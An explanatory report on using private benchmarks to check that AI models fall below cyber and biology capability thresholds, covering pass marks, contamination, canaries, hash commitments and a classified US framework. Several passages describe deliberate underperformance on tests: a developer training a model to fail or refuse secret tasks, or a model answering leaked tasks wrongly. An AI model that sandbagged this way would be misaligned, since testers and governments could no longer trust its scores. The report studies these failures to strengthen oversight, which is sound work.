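# Checking with secret benchmarks that a released AI model is below a capability threshold

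## What is being checked, and why the tests are kept secret

A capability threshold is an agreed level of ability in a stated field, such as cyberattack or biology. An AI model must either stay below it or follow extra rules once above it. AI companies write such thresholds into their safety policies, and researchers have proposed similar rules for agreements between states. Testers usually use a benchmark suite, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, to check whether a model is below a threshold. They often keep some or all of the tasks secret so that developers cannot prepare a model for them. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the result, which causes much of the practical difficulty.

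On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released a language model called Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, can run the model on their own machines, change it and remove its safeguards. Before July 27, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3 could hack.

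CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 performed well below the strongest US models. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Another test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks that require working attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

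The two institutes compared Kimi K3 with other models and did not hold it to a formal threshold. If governments had agreed that nobody may publish the weights of a model that can take over a small company network by itself, the institutes would have needed to decide whether Kimi K3 was below that threshold. Its average of 17 steps suggests that it is, but the one completed attack suggests otherwise. The testers would also have had only eleven days to decide, and their set of tests would have been incomplete because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run.

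Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even after establishing beyond doubt that a model scores below some number on a risk test, one still needs a separate analysis of whether requiring such a score addresses the danger that prompted the rule.

### Three parties and what they hide

Such a check involves the developer that made the model, the tester that runs the suite, and the party that relies on the verdict. The relying party may be a ministry deciding on a release, a company that wants to use the model, or a foreign government. One body can fill two of these roles, as when a government institute tests for its own government.

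Developers also test their own models, but their claims show why outside testing is needed. In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data so that an open release would not advance the frontier of cyber capability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own benchmark, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures, and the curbed model still did better than its predecessor. Readers of the announcement cannot tell how hard the tasks were or what score would count as dangerous.

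The developer wants to protect its training data and methods, as well as the weights if it does not plan to publish them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the forum's member companies, all large AI companies, says that outsiders may be unable to repeat a company's tests exactly because of trade secrets and infrastructure that the company cannot safely share.

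The tester wants to keep the tasks and answers secret. In some fields, another reason for secrecy is that the test itself contains sensitive information, as a good test of weapons knowledge does. According to the forum's report, outside assessors are particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where the developer may lack the data or expertise to write the test.

The relying party mostly wants to see what the other two parties are hiding, but a government in that role may also have secrets. For example, test tasks that copy the weak points of its networks would show a rival where to attack. The demands are strictest between rival states. Baker and colleagues look for methods that protect models, data and code from theft and still work against a state determined to conceal a violation.

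### How a test runs

The simplest benchmarks resemble school examinations. The tester sends each question to the model, marks the answer against a key or a set of criteria, and reports the share of correct answers. One example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions about processes that could serve a harmless purpose or a harmful one. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that roughly 30 models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and that the best models answered about 67 per cent correctly.

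Tests of hacking need a more elaborate setup, because the model has to act. One example is Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network to date. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts on a computer that has access to the network, but it has no login for the network. Its goal is to obtain the administrator's password for the research part of the network, in the scrambled form in which Windows stores it. The tester gives the model only this goal. Software around the model, called the harness, repeatedly passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output until the model succeeds or reaches a limit. Scoring is easy, because the tester only has to check whether the model recovered the right string of characters.

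Many tasks give partial credit. The Last Ones counts steps, and ExploitBench counts milestones on the way from crashing a program to controlling it. The limits on each attempt matter as much as the scoring rule. Kimi K3's testers allowed 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) per attempt. The median run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, which discourages testers from repeating such a long task hundreds of times.

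Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a tester needs no permission to check it. The tester can run it on a closed computer, where the developer never sees the tasks, and can train it further to see what a determined user would get out of it. AISI planned to put Kimi K3 through its regular tests once the weights were public, and Moonshot later released them, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes. The drawback is that the verdict comes late, when thousands of people have already copied the files and nobody can recall them.

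A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and the tester reaches it through an interface that the developer controls. If the test finds that the model is above the threshold, the developer can still withdraw or restrict it. But running the test sends the secret tasks to the developer, who should not see them. The tester also depends on the developer's willingness to grant access and switch off the safeguards. Testers ran the US models in the Kimi K3 comparison with safeguards disabled. Developers may not always cooperate. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give AISI access to new models, although AISI did publish results for a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on December 1.

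### Why "below" is harder to show than "above"

If a model breaks into a network once under fair conditions, it is capable of doing so, even if it fails on every later attempt. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because it can fail for unrelated reasons. The harness may lack a tool it needed, the token limit may have cut it off, or it may have been unlucky. Safeguards may also have made it refuse, which looks the same as inability in a table of scores.

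A model that can complete a task may still fail every attempt by chance. Suppose a model completes The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, on average, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, and the chance that it fails ten times in a row is about 35 per cent. So a tester who gave such a model ten attempts would see no success in roughly one case out of three, and might report that the model cannot complete the task.

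In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two models succeeded in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. These results show that the newer models could do the task, but GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with a different harness or a larger budget. AISI wrote that readers should take even the successful models' figures as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software around the model, more money or a human helper could all have improved them. Clearing a model requires a ceiling on what it can do, which these figures do not provide.

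Successes also need careful interpretation. AISI found that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than intended. The network had no human defenders, and the testers had turned off one of the usual Windows protections. A senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. One success proves that a model can do the task, but how closely the task resembles the danger is a matter of judgement. A success may also be worthless as evidence if the answer was in the model's training data. Testers can investigate a suspicious success because they have a record of what the model did, but they have no comparable record of what a model could have done and didn't.

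A tester can therefore clear a model that is over the threshold (a false pass) or withhold clearance from one that is under it (a false fail). Weak testing makes a false pass more likely. So does a developer's wish to finish the testing quickly, because a company that wants a low score has no reason to help the tester find a higher one.

### The secrecy dilemma

Ordinary benchmarks suffer from contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes test tasks or answers, raising its score without raising its ability. The Semafor opinion column *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares benchmarks to take-home tests and calls them fairly easy to cheat on. Arguing for DualChem, Max Fenkell of Scale AI similarly told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need their own tests with data that no model has been exposed to.

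Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but in a threshold check the developer wants a low one. Accidental contamination would hurt the developer by making the model look more dangerous than it is. Deliberate cheating would lower the score instead. A developer that had the tasks could train its model to fail or refuse them, bringing the score below the threshold while leaving the rest of the model's hacking ability intact. Moonshot's filtering of its training data was openly declared and aimed at the whole field, but it does show that training choices can move a cyber score by almost ten points. A less honest company that had the tasks could get a similar drop with much less effort.

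This is why testers use a private suite, a set of benchmarks whose tasks and answers only the tester knows. The secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that outsiders repeat tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold, and those results are the most likely to decide a verdict. To repeat the tests, outsiders may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and the marking scheme. Reviewers also want to see whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking skill or only skill at puzzles. A tester who keeps the tasks secret cannot give outsiders any of this. The public knows about the misconfigured router in Zero Energy because AISI chose to write about it. If a test stayed entirely secret, the same mistake could decide a verdict without outsiders hearing of it, and a developer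 that failed the check would have only the tester's word that the tasks were sound.

Publishing the suite afterwards would answer the doubts, but the suite could then no longer serve as a secret test. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. As a compromise, the Kimi K3 assessment used both public and private benchmarks. ExploitBench is public, so others can rerun those 41 tasks, but developers can also study them.

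One old tool from computer security loosens the dilemma a little. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A standard procedure such as SHA-256 turns any file, whether one line of text or a model's complete weights, into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint, or to work back from the fingerprint to the file. (If the file is so short that an outsider could guess it, the author adds some random characters first, so that guessing and comparing does not help.)

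This lets people commit to a file without revealing it. Before the test, the tester publishes the fingerprint of its suite. If a dispute arises later, the tester gives the suite to a referee both sides accept, who recomputes the fingerprint. If the two strings match, the tester has not swapped or altered any tasks since publication. A developer can do the same with its weights, so that others can compare the file it gave the tester with the file it released. Baker and colleagues observe that much of verification consists of identifying which models, data and code a party used, and for files a hash does that with little computation. A hash does not show whether the tasks were good or whether the tester marked them honestly. With a hosted model, the tester sees only answers, and a fingerprint cannot show which file produced them.

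### Who does the testing, and in what order

In the United States, CAISI, a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this work and has also tested Chinese models. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. AISI, founded in 2023, is a directorate of the British science and technology ministry. Private evaluators include Gray Swan, a start-up whose public tracker covers 17 safety benchmarks (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found few organisations able to do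 such work, and no technical standards that would make their results comparable. Participation is largely voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a White House framework that invites companies to submit models but does not compel them.

The testing has the same steps no matter who does it. If the tester is a rival country, each step has to work even though each side expects the other to cheat.

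1. Set the pass mark, the score on a given suite that stands in for the capability threshold.
2. Build the private suite and guard it.
3. Get access to the right model, meaning the one that the developer releases, without exposing the tasks or the weights.
4. Draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, which testers call elicitation.
5. Decide from the scores whether the model is below the threshold, with allowance for chance.
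6. Report the verdict to people who have not seen the tasks and may dispute it.

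## Turning a capability threshold into a pass mark

A capability threshold is a description in words. For example, it might rule out any model that gives an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. Tests produce numbers, so before anyone can test for the threshold, somebody has to choose a pass mark, the score that stands in for it. That choice takes several steps of expert judgement, and a mistake at any of them can cause a false pass even if the tester runs the suite flawlessly.

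### From a feared harm to a number

In the biological case, the harm is that someone with little training uses a model to make and release a dangerous virus. The tester has to work out which of the model's abilities would let such a person succeed. Suppose biosecurity experts believe that these people mostly fail because laboratory work goes wrong in ways that textbooks do not explain. The dangerous ability is then troubleshooting, which means explaining why an experiment failed and what to try next. The tester writes questions about failed experiments, decides what share of correct answers would amount to serious help, and sets the pass mark somewhat lower as a safety margin.

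The experts may have picked the wrong ability. If the usual obstacle is buying the materials without attracting attention, a model that is poor at troubleshooting could still be dangerous. Cyber thresholds have a similar weakness. The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Kimi K3 attacked, measures how far a model gets by itself. But a skilled criminal may only want help with the one step he can't do, and a model that gets stuck halfway through the network may still be able to give him that help.

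The tasks may also be a poor sample of the ability. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures only knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Hacking tests may be even further from reality. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that testers were measuring "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals" and were far from knowing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

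Even with good tasks, small details of marking can change the score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, gives an example from its tests of Beam and 12 other open-weight models. The instructions for three biology tests showed the answer format with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the marking software then treated clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before marking. A tester who overlooked it would have recorded scores that were too low, and in a threshold check that could clear a model that should fail.

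These uncertainties add up. Suppose a tester is 90 per cent confident about each of four things: the ability, the tasks, the marking and the chosen score. If the possible mistakes are independent, the tester should be only about 66 per cent confident (0.9^4) that all four are right.

### What low and high scores can show

A low score on the tasks can show that a model is unable to cause a harm in a particular way. This holds only if causing the harm that way really requires a certain ability, any model with that ability would do well on the tasks, and the tester has drawn out the model's best performance.

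A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the ability tested may be only one of many things an attacker needs. Someone with perfect troubleshooting advice still needs equipment, materials and manual skill. Reflection cautions that its question-and-answer test scores do not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve its user's results at the bench.

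Testers can therefore use cheap written tests to clear weak models, and keep expensive tests for models that score highly. An expensive test might compare volunteers doing laboratory work with and without the model's help. If a tester has only the written test and a model scores highly, failing the model may block a harmless product, while passing it means relying on an argument that something other than the measured ability will stop an attacker.

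### Human experts as the yardstick

A natural way to set the pass mark is to give the same test to human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test is an example. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which are about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others.

The July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 107 need no images. Experts answered 21.1 per cent of those 107 correctly. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on these questions, three times each. GLM-5.2 scored highest with 56.4 per cent, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5 per cent, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 52 per cent each, and Kimi K3 with 50.5 per cent. The best hosted models, which Reflection did not test, may do better.

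The marking rule explains much of the experts' surprisingly low score. Suppose every question had seven statements, and a virologist judged each one correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. She would get a whole question right only 21 per cent of the time (0.8^7). A model that judged 91 per cent of the statements correctly would get 52 per cent of the questions right. A modest advantage on single statements can therefore more than double the score, so it would be misleading to describe Beam as "twice as good as an expert".

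Two other SecureBio tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* also have human reference scores. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge, and World-Class Biology requires written answers to research problems.

| Test | Human reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
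| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The human baselines are measured in different ways. According to SecureBio, a score of 33 per cent on the molecular biology test is above the median of experts who each answered questions from their own field. For World-Class Biology, 14 per cent is above the mean score of biologists with doctorates. A tester who switches between the median and the mean, or lets experts choose their field, changes the pass mark even though the model's danger stays the same.

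Without an expert baseline, nobody can tell whether the best models' 67 per cent on the chemistry suite DualChem is alarming. But expert level may be the wrong place for the line. A novice starts from almost nothing, so a model well below expert level might give him dangerous help. If his real difficulty is handling a pipette, even a model above expert level might be no use to him. On the molecular biology test, all 13 models beat the human reference, the weakest with 43.2 per cent, so a government that adopted that reference as its pass mark today would fail all of them, although people can already download them.

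### An earlier model, or a single task

Reflection did not treat expert level as a reason to withhold Beam. It rated the model's risk as "Limited" in biology and three other fields, which under its framework means that releasing Beam does not materially help attackers beyond what similar open-weight models already offer.

A sensible argument for this is that GLM-5.2 beats Beam on the virology test, so an attacker who wants virology advice would gain little from Beam. The comparison is also robust, because badly worded questions and quirks in the marking affect both models and partly cancel out. A tester can run a reference model through a private suite in an afternoon, whereas recruiting dozens of virologists takes far longer and means showing them the secret questions.

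The weakness is that the released reference model may itself be dangerous, in which case another dangerous model can pass. The pass mark can also rise over time. If each new model may score up to three points above the best one available, five releases could raise the best score by 15 points without any model failing. Testers can address both problems by keeping one reference model for years and choosing one that somebody has examined closely, rather than whichever model is on the market.

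A tester can replace the score with a bottleneck task, a step the harm requires, and fail any model that completes it. In ExploitBench, the set of attacks on a browser engine, that step could be running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 never did this, so it would pass. If the bottleneck were completing The Last Ones, Kimi K3 would fail because it succeeded once, regardless of its average.

This method is easy to explain to a minister, and it keeps failures at harmless tasks from averaging out success at a dangerous one. But it works only if attackers can't avoid the step. An attacker who cannot find a new way into a browser can buy one, or log in with a stolen password. The testing company Irregular released a benchmark in June 2026 that covers several candidate steps: running code on a remote machine, gaining higher privileges on it and reaching a restricted part of the network. Anyone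 who uses one of these as a bottleneck has to show that attackers have no practical way around it.

### A common scale of ability

A score of 50 per cent means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the tasks are. This becomes a practical problem when a tester has to replace tasks that have leaked. Designers of school examinations have long had the same problem, and many of them use item response theory. It places the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers on one scale. CAISI also uses it to compare models. A common version of the formula is

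P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that the model completes the task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty. The number a measures how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. The statistician estimates all these numbers together from a table of which models completed which tasks.

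Suppose experts have set the danger threshold at an ability of 1. The tester has a suite of five tasks with difficulties −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a is 1 for all of them. A model exactly at the threshold would have chances of 88, 73, 50, 27 and 12 per cent of completing them. On average it would complete 2.5 of the five tasks, so the threshold corresponds to a score of 50 per cent.

Suppose the easy tasks then leak and the tester builds a harder suite with difficulties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The same model has chances of 50, 27, 12, 5 and 2 per cent of solving them, which gives an expected score of 19 per cent. That score now corresponds to the same threshold as before. A tester who kept the old pass mark of 50 per cent would clear models far above the threshold. To avoid this, the tester must run some models on both suites or include some of the same tasks in both, so that the statistician can put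 all the tasks on one scale.

The same calculation can also estimate a model's ability from its score. A model that completes two of the five tasks in the first suite has an estimated ability of about 0.4, which is below the threshold. But with only five tasks, the uncertainty in that estimate is larger than its distance from the threshold, so a real suite needs many more tasks.

Item response theory cannot show which level of ability is dangerous, so somebody still has to place the threshold on the scale, usually by giving experts the same tasks or by locating a well-understood model on it. The formula above also assumes that one number describes a model's ability, so that models which complete hard tasks nearly always complete easy ones. This assumption could fail for a model like Moonshot's, because Moonshot filtered hacking material from its training data. Such a model may be strong in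 general programming and weak in attacks, or the reverse if someone trains it for attacks alone. On a scale that mixes both kinds of task, it would get a middling number that describes neither ability. The scale for a threshold check should therefore contain only tasks that require the dangerous ability.

### The margin, and tests that models outgrow

The pass mark should be lower than the score that corresponds to the threshold, because scores vary by chance and because people find ways to get more out of a model after its release. Slater told Axios that Armadin's own AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise. That is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is even roughly right, a score from release day can be out of date within a month.

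The same margin in percentage points corresponds to different changes in ability on different suites. In the example above, suppose the tester expects users to raise a model's ability by 0.5 after release, so the model must be at 0.5 or below on the day of the test. This lowers the pass mark from 50 to about 42 per cent on the easier suite, and from 19 to about 14 per cent on the harder one. Subtracting eight points from both marks would make the test on the harder suite much stricter than intended.

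No formula gives the right size for the margin. A tester could get some guidance by rerunning older models with today's tools and comparing the results with their scores at release. A wider margin catches more dangerous models but also blocks more harmless ones, including models that defenders would use to repair their software. The choice depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false fail, which is more a political question than a technical one.

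Even a well-chosen pass mark does not last, because benchmark suites saturate. Once the strongest models complete nearly all of a suite, it can no longer show which of them is stronger. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Axios quotes, warned that tests meant to be hard for years now saturate within months. According to Slater, Armadin had concluded by late 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated".

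A saturated suite is still somewhat useful for a threshold check. A model that fails easy tasks is very probably below the threshold, so the suite can clear weak models quickly. It cannot clear the newest models, because they all score above the mark. The tester then has to find out whether they are all dangerous or the mark was always too low. There will be pressure to assume the mark was too low, since a test that no new product passes is unpopular. A tester who raises the mark should have new evidence about the danger, and the fact that every new model scores above the mark is not such evidence.

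### The classified threshold in the 2026 executive order

The United States has set a threshold for hacking ability that the public cannot see. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, after consultation with other officials. This could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model meets it. In its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists takes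 it to mean both.

The order binds the agencies, not the developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model is above the threshold. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer may help choose those partners, which will use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, so a model above the threshold can still go on sale. The section does not cover biological or chemical dangers.

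Formally voluntary rules can still pressure companies. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days while officials were still drafting the framework. She suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would hurt them more.

The government finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The one known participant is OpenAI, whose head, Sam Altman, said it had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive" (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models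 remains hidden*). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results.

The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1. Allen (2026) announced the suit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, which described the framework as covering certain models whose code is not public. If that is right, the framework excludes open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had also asked the White House to publish the framework.

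On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the government's letter, lists a seven-page framework dated July 31 among them. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated June 25, so officials were apparently treating at least one model as covered five weeks before they had a final framework. It is not known which benchmark, if any, they used to decide that.

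### Whether developers should see the line

A tester can hide the written description of the threshold, the pass mark and the tasks. The case for hiding the tasks is strong, because a developer could train on them, but it is weaker for the other two.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A secret pass mark also makes it harder to cheat efficiently. A developer has to give up some performance to stay below the mark, and if it doesn't know the mark, it has to give up more than necessary to leave a wide margin. Secrecy also lets officials lower the mark quickly when they learn of a new kind of attack, without announcing what they have learned.

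This protection weakens with use, because a developer learns from each submission whether its model was above or below the pass mark. A large company with many models can narrow down the pass mark after a few submissions, while a small company with one model has to guess.

The main objection to a secret pass mark is that outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it consistently. Officials could set it after seeing a model's score, or set it differently for a company they dislike. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models first, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The extra step would take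 time, which matters because the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

Secrecy also deprives researchers of results they could learn from. In June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked that CAISI's research stay public as far as possible, partly because its earlier reports had warned American companies about security flaws in Chinese models.

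De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades the US government has published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies know when the rules apply to them, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. She wants a similar public threshold for AI. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, whereas a model's measured hacking ability depends on who tests it and how. But it shows that a government can publish a threshold without revealing its test.

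A government could, for example, announce that the threshold is the ability to take over a company network of 20 machines without human help, without revealing any tasks or scores. Before each test, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the pass mark combined with some random characters. If a developer disputed the verdict, a referee with a security clearance could then confirm that officials had not changed the pass mark after seeing the result, but not that it was set at the right level.

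## Building a private suite and keeping it private

A tester who has chosen a pass mark needs tasks that no developer has trained on. Writing good ones takes months, and anyone who handles them afterwards can leak them. The effort is worthwhile only if training on the tasks beforehand changes a model's score.

### What models gain from a test they have seen

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested models on GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021, and on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. A model that had learned arithmetic should do equally well on both, so a lower score on GSM1k would suggest that it had partly memorised GSM8k.

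The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers at Scale AI tried to match their difficulty. Annotators wrote the new problems without using a language model, after seeing three GSM8k problems of similar difficulty. Other annotators then looked at groups of four old problems and one new one, and tried to spot the new one. They succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, barely better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

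The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Scores dropped for nearly every size of model in the Phi and Mistral families, but hardly at all for the strongest models of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because strong models could reason well enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones.

A model's memory of a task matters more when the task is hard or badly described. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from public software projects, and a model passes a task if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see. In the audit reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one of the original repairs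 word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, recited details of both the task and its repair.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the name and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark and competes on it, so it is not a neutral judge, but the evidence implicates its own model. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

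More recently, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran five models on both SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, a programming benchmark that it wrote and has not published.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (not public) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
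| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |

GLM-5.2 is within six points of GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark but 36 points behind on the private one. The larger gap could come from contamination, from differences between the tasks, or both. On PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another language, and some models may be worse at that. To separate the two explanations, CAISI would need matched pairs of old and new tasks, as in GSM1k.

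OpenAI's audit also suggests that a developer could use leaked tasks to lower a score. A model that recognises a task well enough to recite the answer could learn to give a wrong one.

### Writing, checking and splitting the tasks

The tester should write tasks from scratch, since anything taken from public material may already be in a model's training data. This is harder for hacking tests, which would naturally draw on published security flaws, because those flaws usually come with published fixes. A private suite needs new flaws in software that nobody else has. The tester should also avoid drafting tasks with a hosted model, since that would put the drafts on a developer's computers.

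The tasks should differ from each other, or one leaked task will give away several. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that has run puzzle benchmarks with hidden tasks for years, describes a check for this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on its latest benchmark. The foundation asks whether one program could solve two puzzles and still be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the puzzles are probably too similar.

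Then experts check the tasks. For GSM1k, annotators wrote 2,108 problems. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded every problem where the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A quality audit cut these to 1,375, and matching them to GSM8k left the final 1,205. If tasks pass the two checks at the same rate, a tester who wants 300 sound tasks has to write about 460. GSM1k covers school arithmetic, and biology and hacking tasks probably fail more often.

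Some checks can be automated. The ARC Prize Foundation has a program play each puzzle at random for up to a million moves to make sure that nobody can solve the later levels by accident. It also replays recorded solutions to confirm that they still work. The replay is more important for a threshold check, because every model will fail a task that can no longer be solved, and so will look harmless even if it isn't.

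The tester next divides the tasks into public samples, a working set and a reserve. The samples show outsiders what the test looks like. The tester uses the working set for current checks and doesn't touch the reserve until the working set has leaked or worn out. The tester should assign tasks to these two sets at random so that they are equally hard. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the public evaluation tasks in the foundation's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, turned out easier than the private ones, which made differences between the scores hard to interpret.

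Each file should also contain a canary, a long random string of characters that appears nowhere else. Honest developers search their training data for canaries and delete the files that contain them. The tester can also show a model the first part of the string and ask for the rest. If the missing part has 16 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, a model that has never seen it has about one chance in 18 billion billion of guessing it.

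A dishonest developer can delete the canary string and still train on the tasks. The string must also stay out of the prompts during the test, because a developer could train its model to do badly whenever the string appears. More discreet markers avoid both problems. For example, a hacking task might feature a company with an invented name, and a model that can produce facts about that company must have been trained on the task. If every reviewer's copy uses a different name, the tester can also tell whose copy leaked.

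Finally, the tester retires tasks after use and replaces them, adjusting the pass mark to the difficulty of the new ones. It is best to set the retirement date in advance, because otherwise the tester will be tempted to keep using an old suite for another year. Scale AI, for example, promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three open models from different families reached 95 per cent on it.

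### How ARC Prize hides its tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation has had to solve the same practical problem as a government tester, although it wants to measure progress towards general intelligence and looks for high scores. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of 135 small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The foundation has published 25 of them as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test hosted models, and keeps the last 55 fully private for its prize competition.

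The foundation calls one hidden set "semi-private" because it has to send the games to the developer's computers when it tests a hosted model, and it accepts that some may leak over time. Only a very small number of trusted partners receive the fully private set. The previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, had the same arrangement, with 120 tasks in each hidden set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes its private set as only "theoretically free from leakage".

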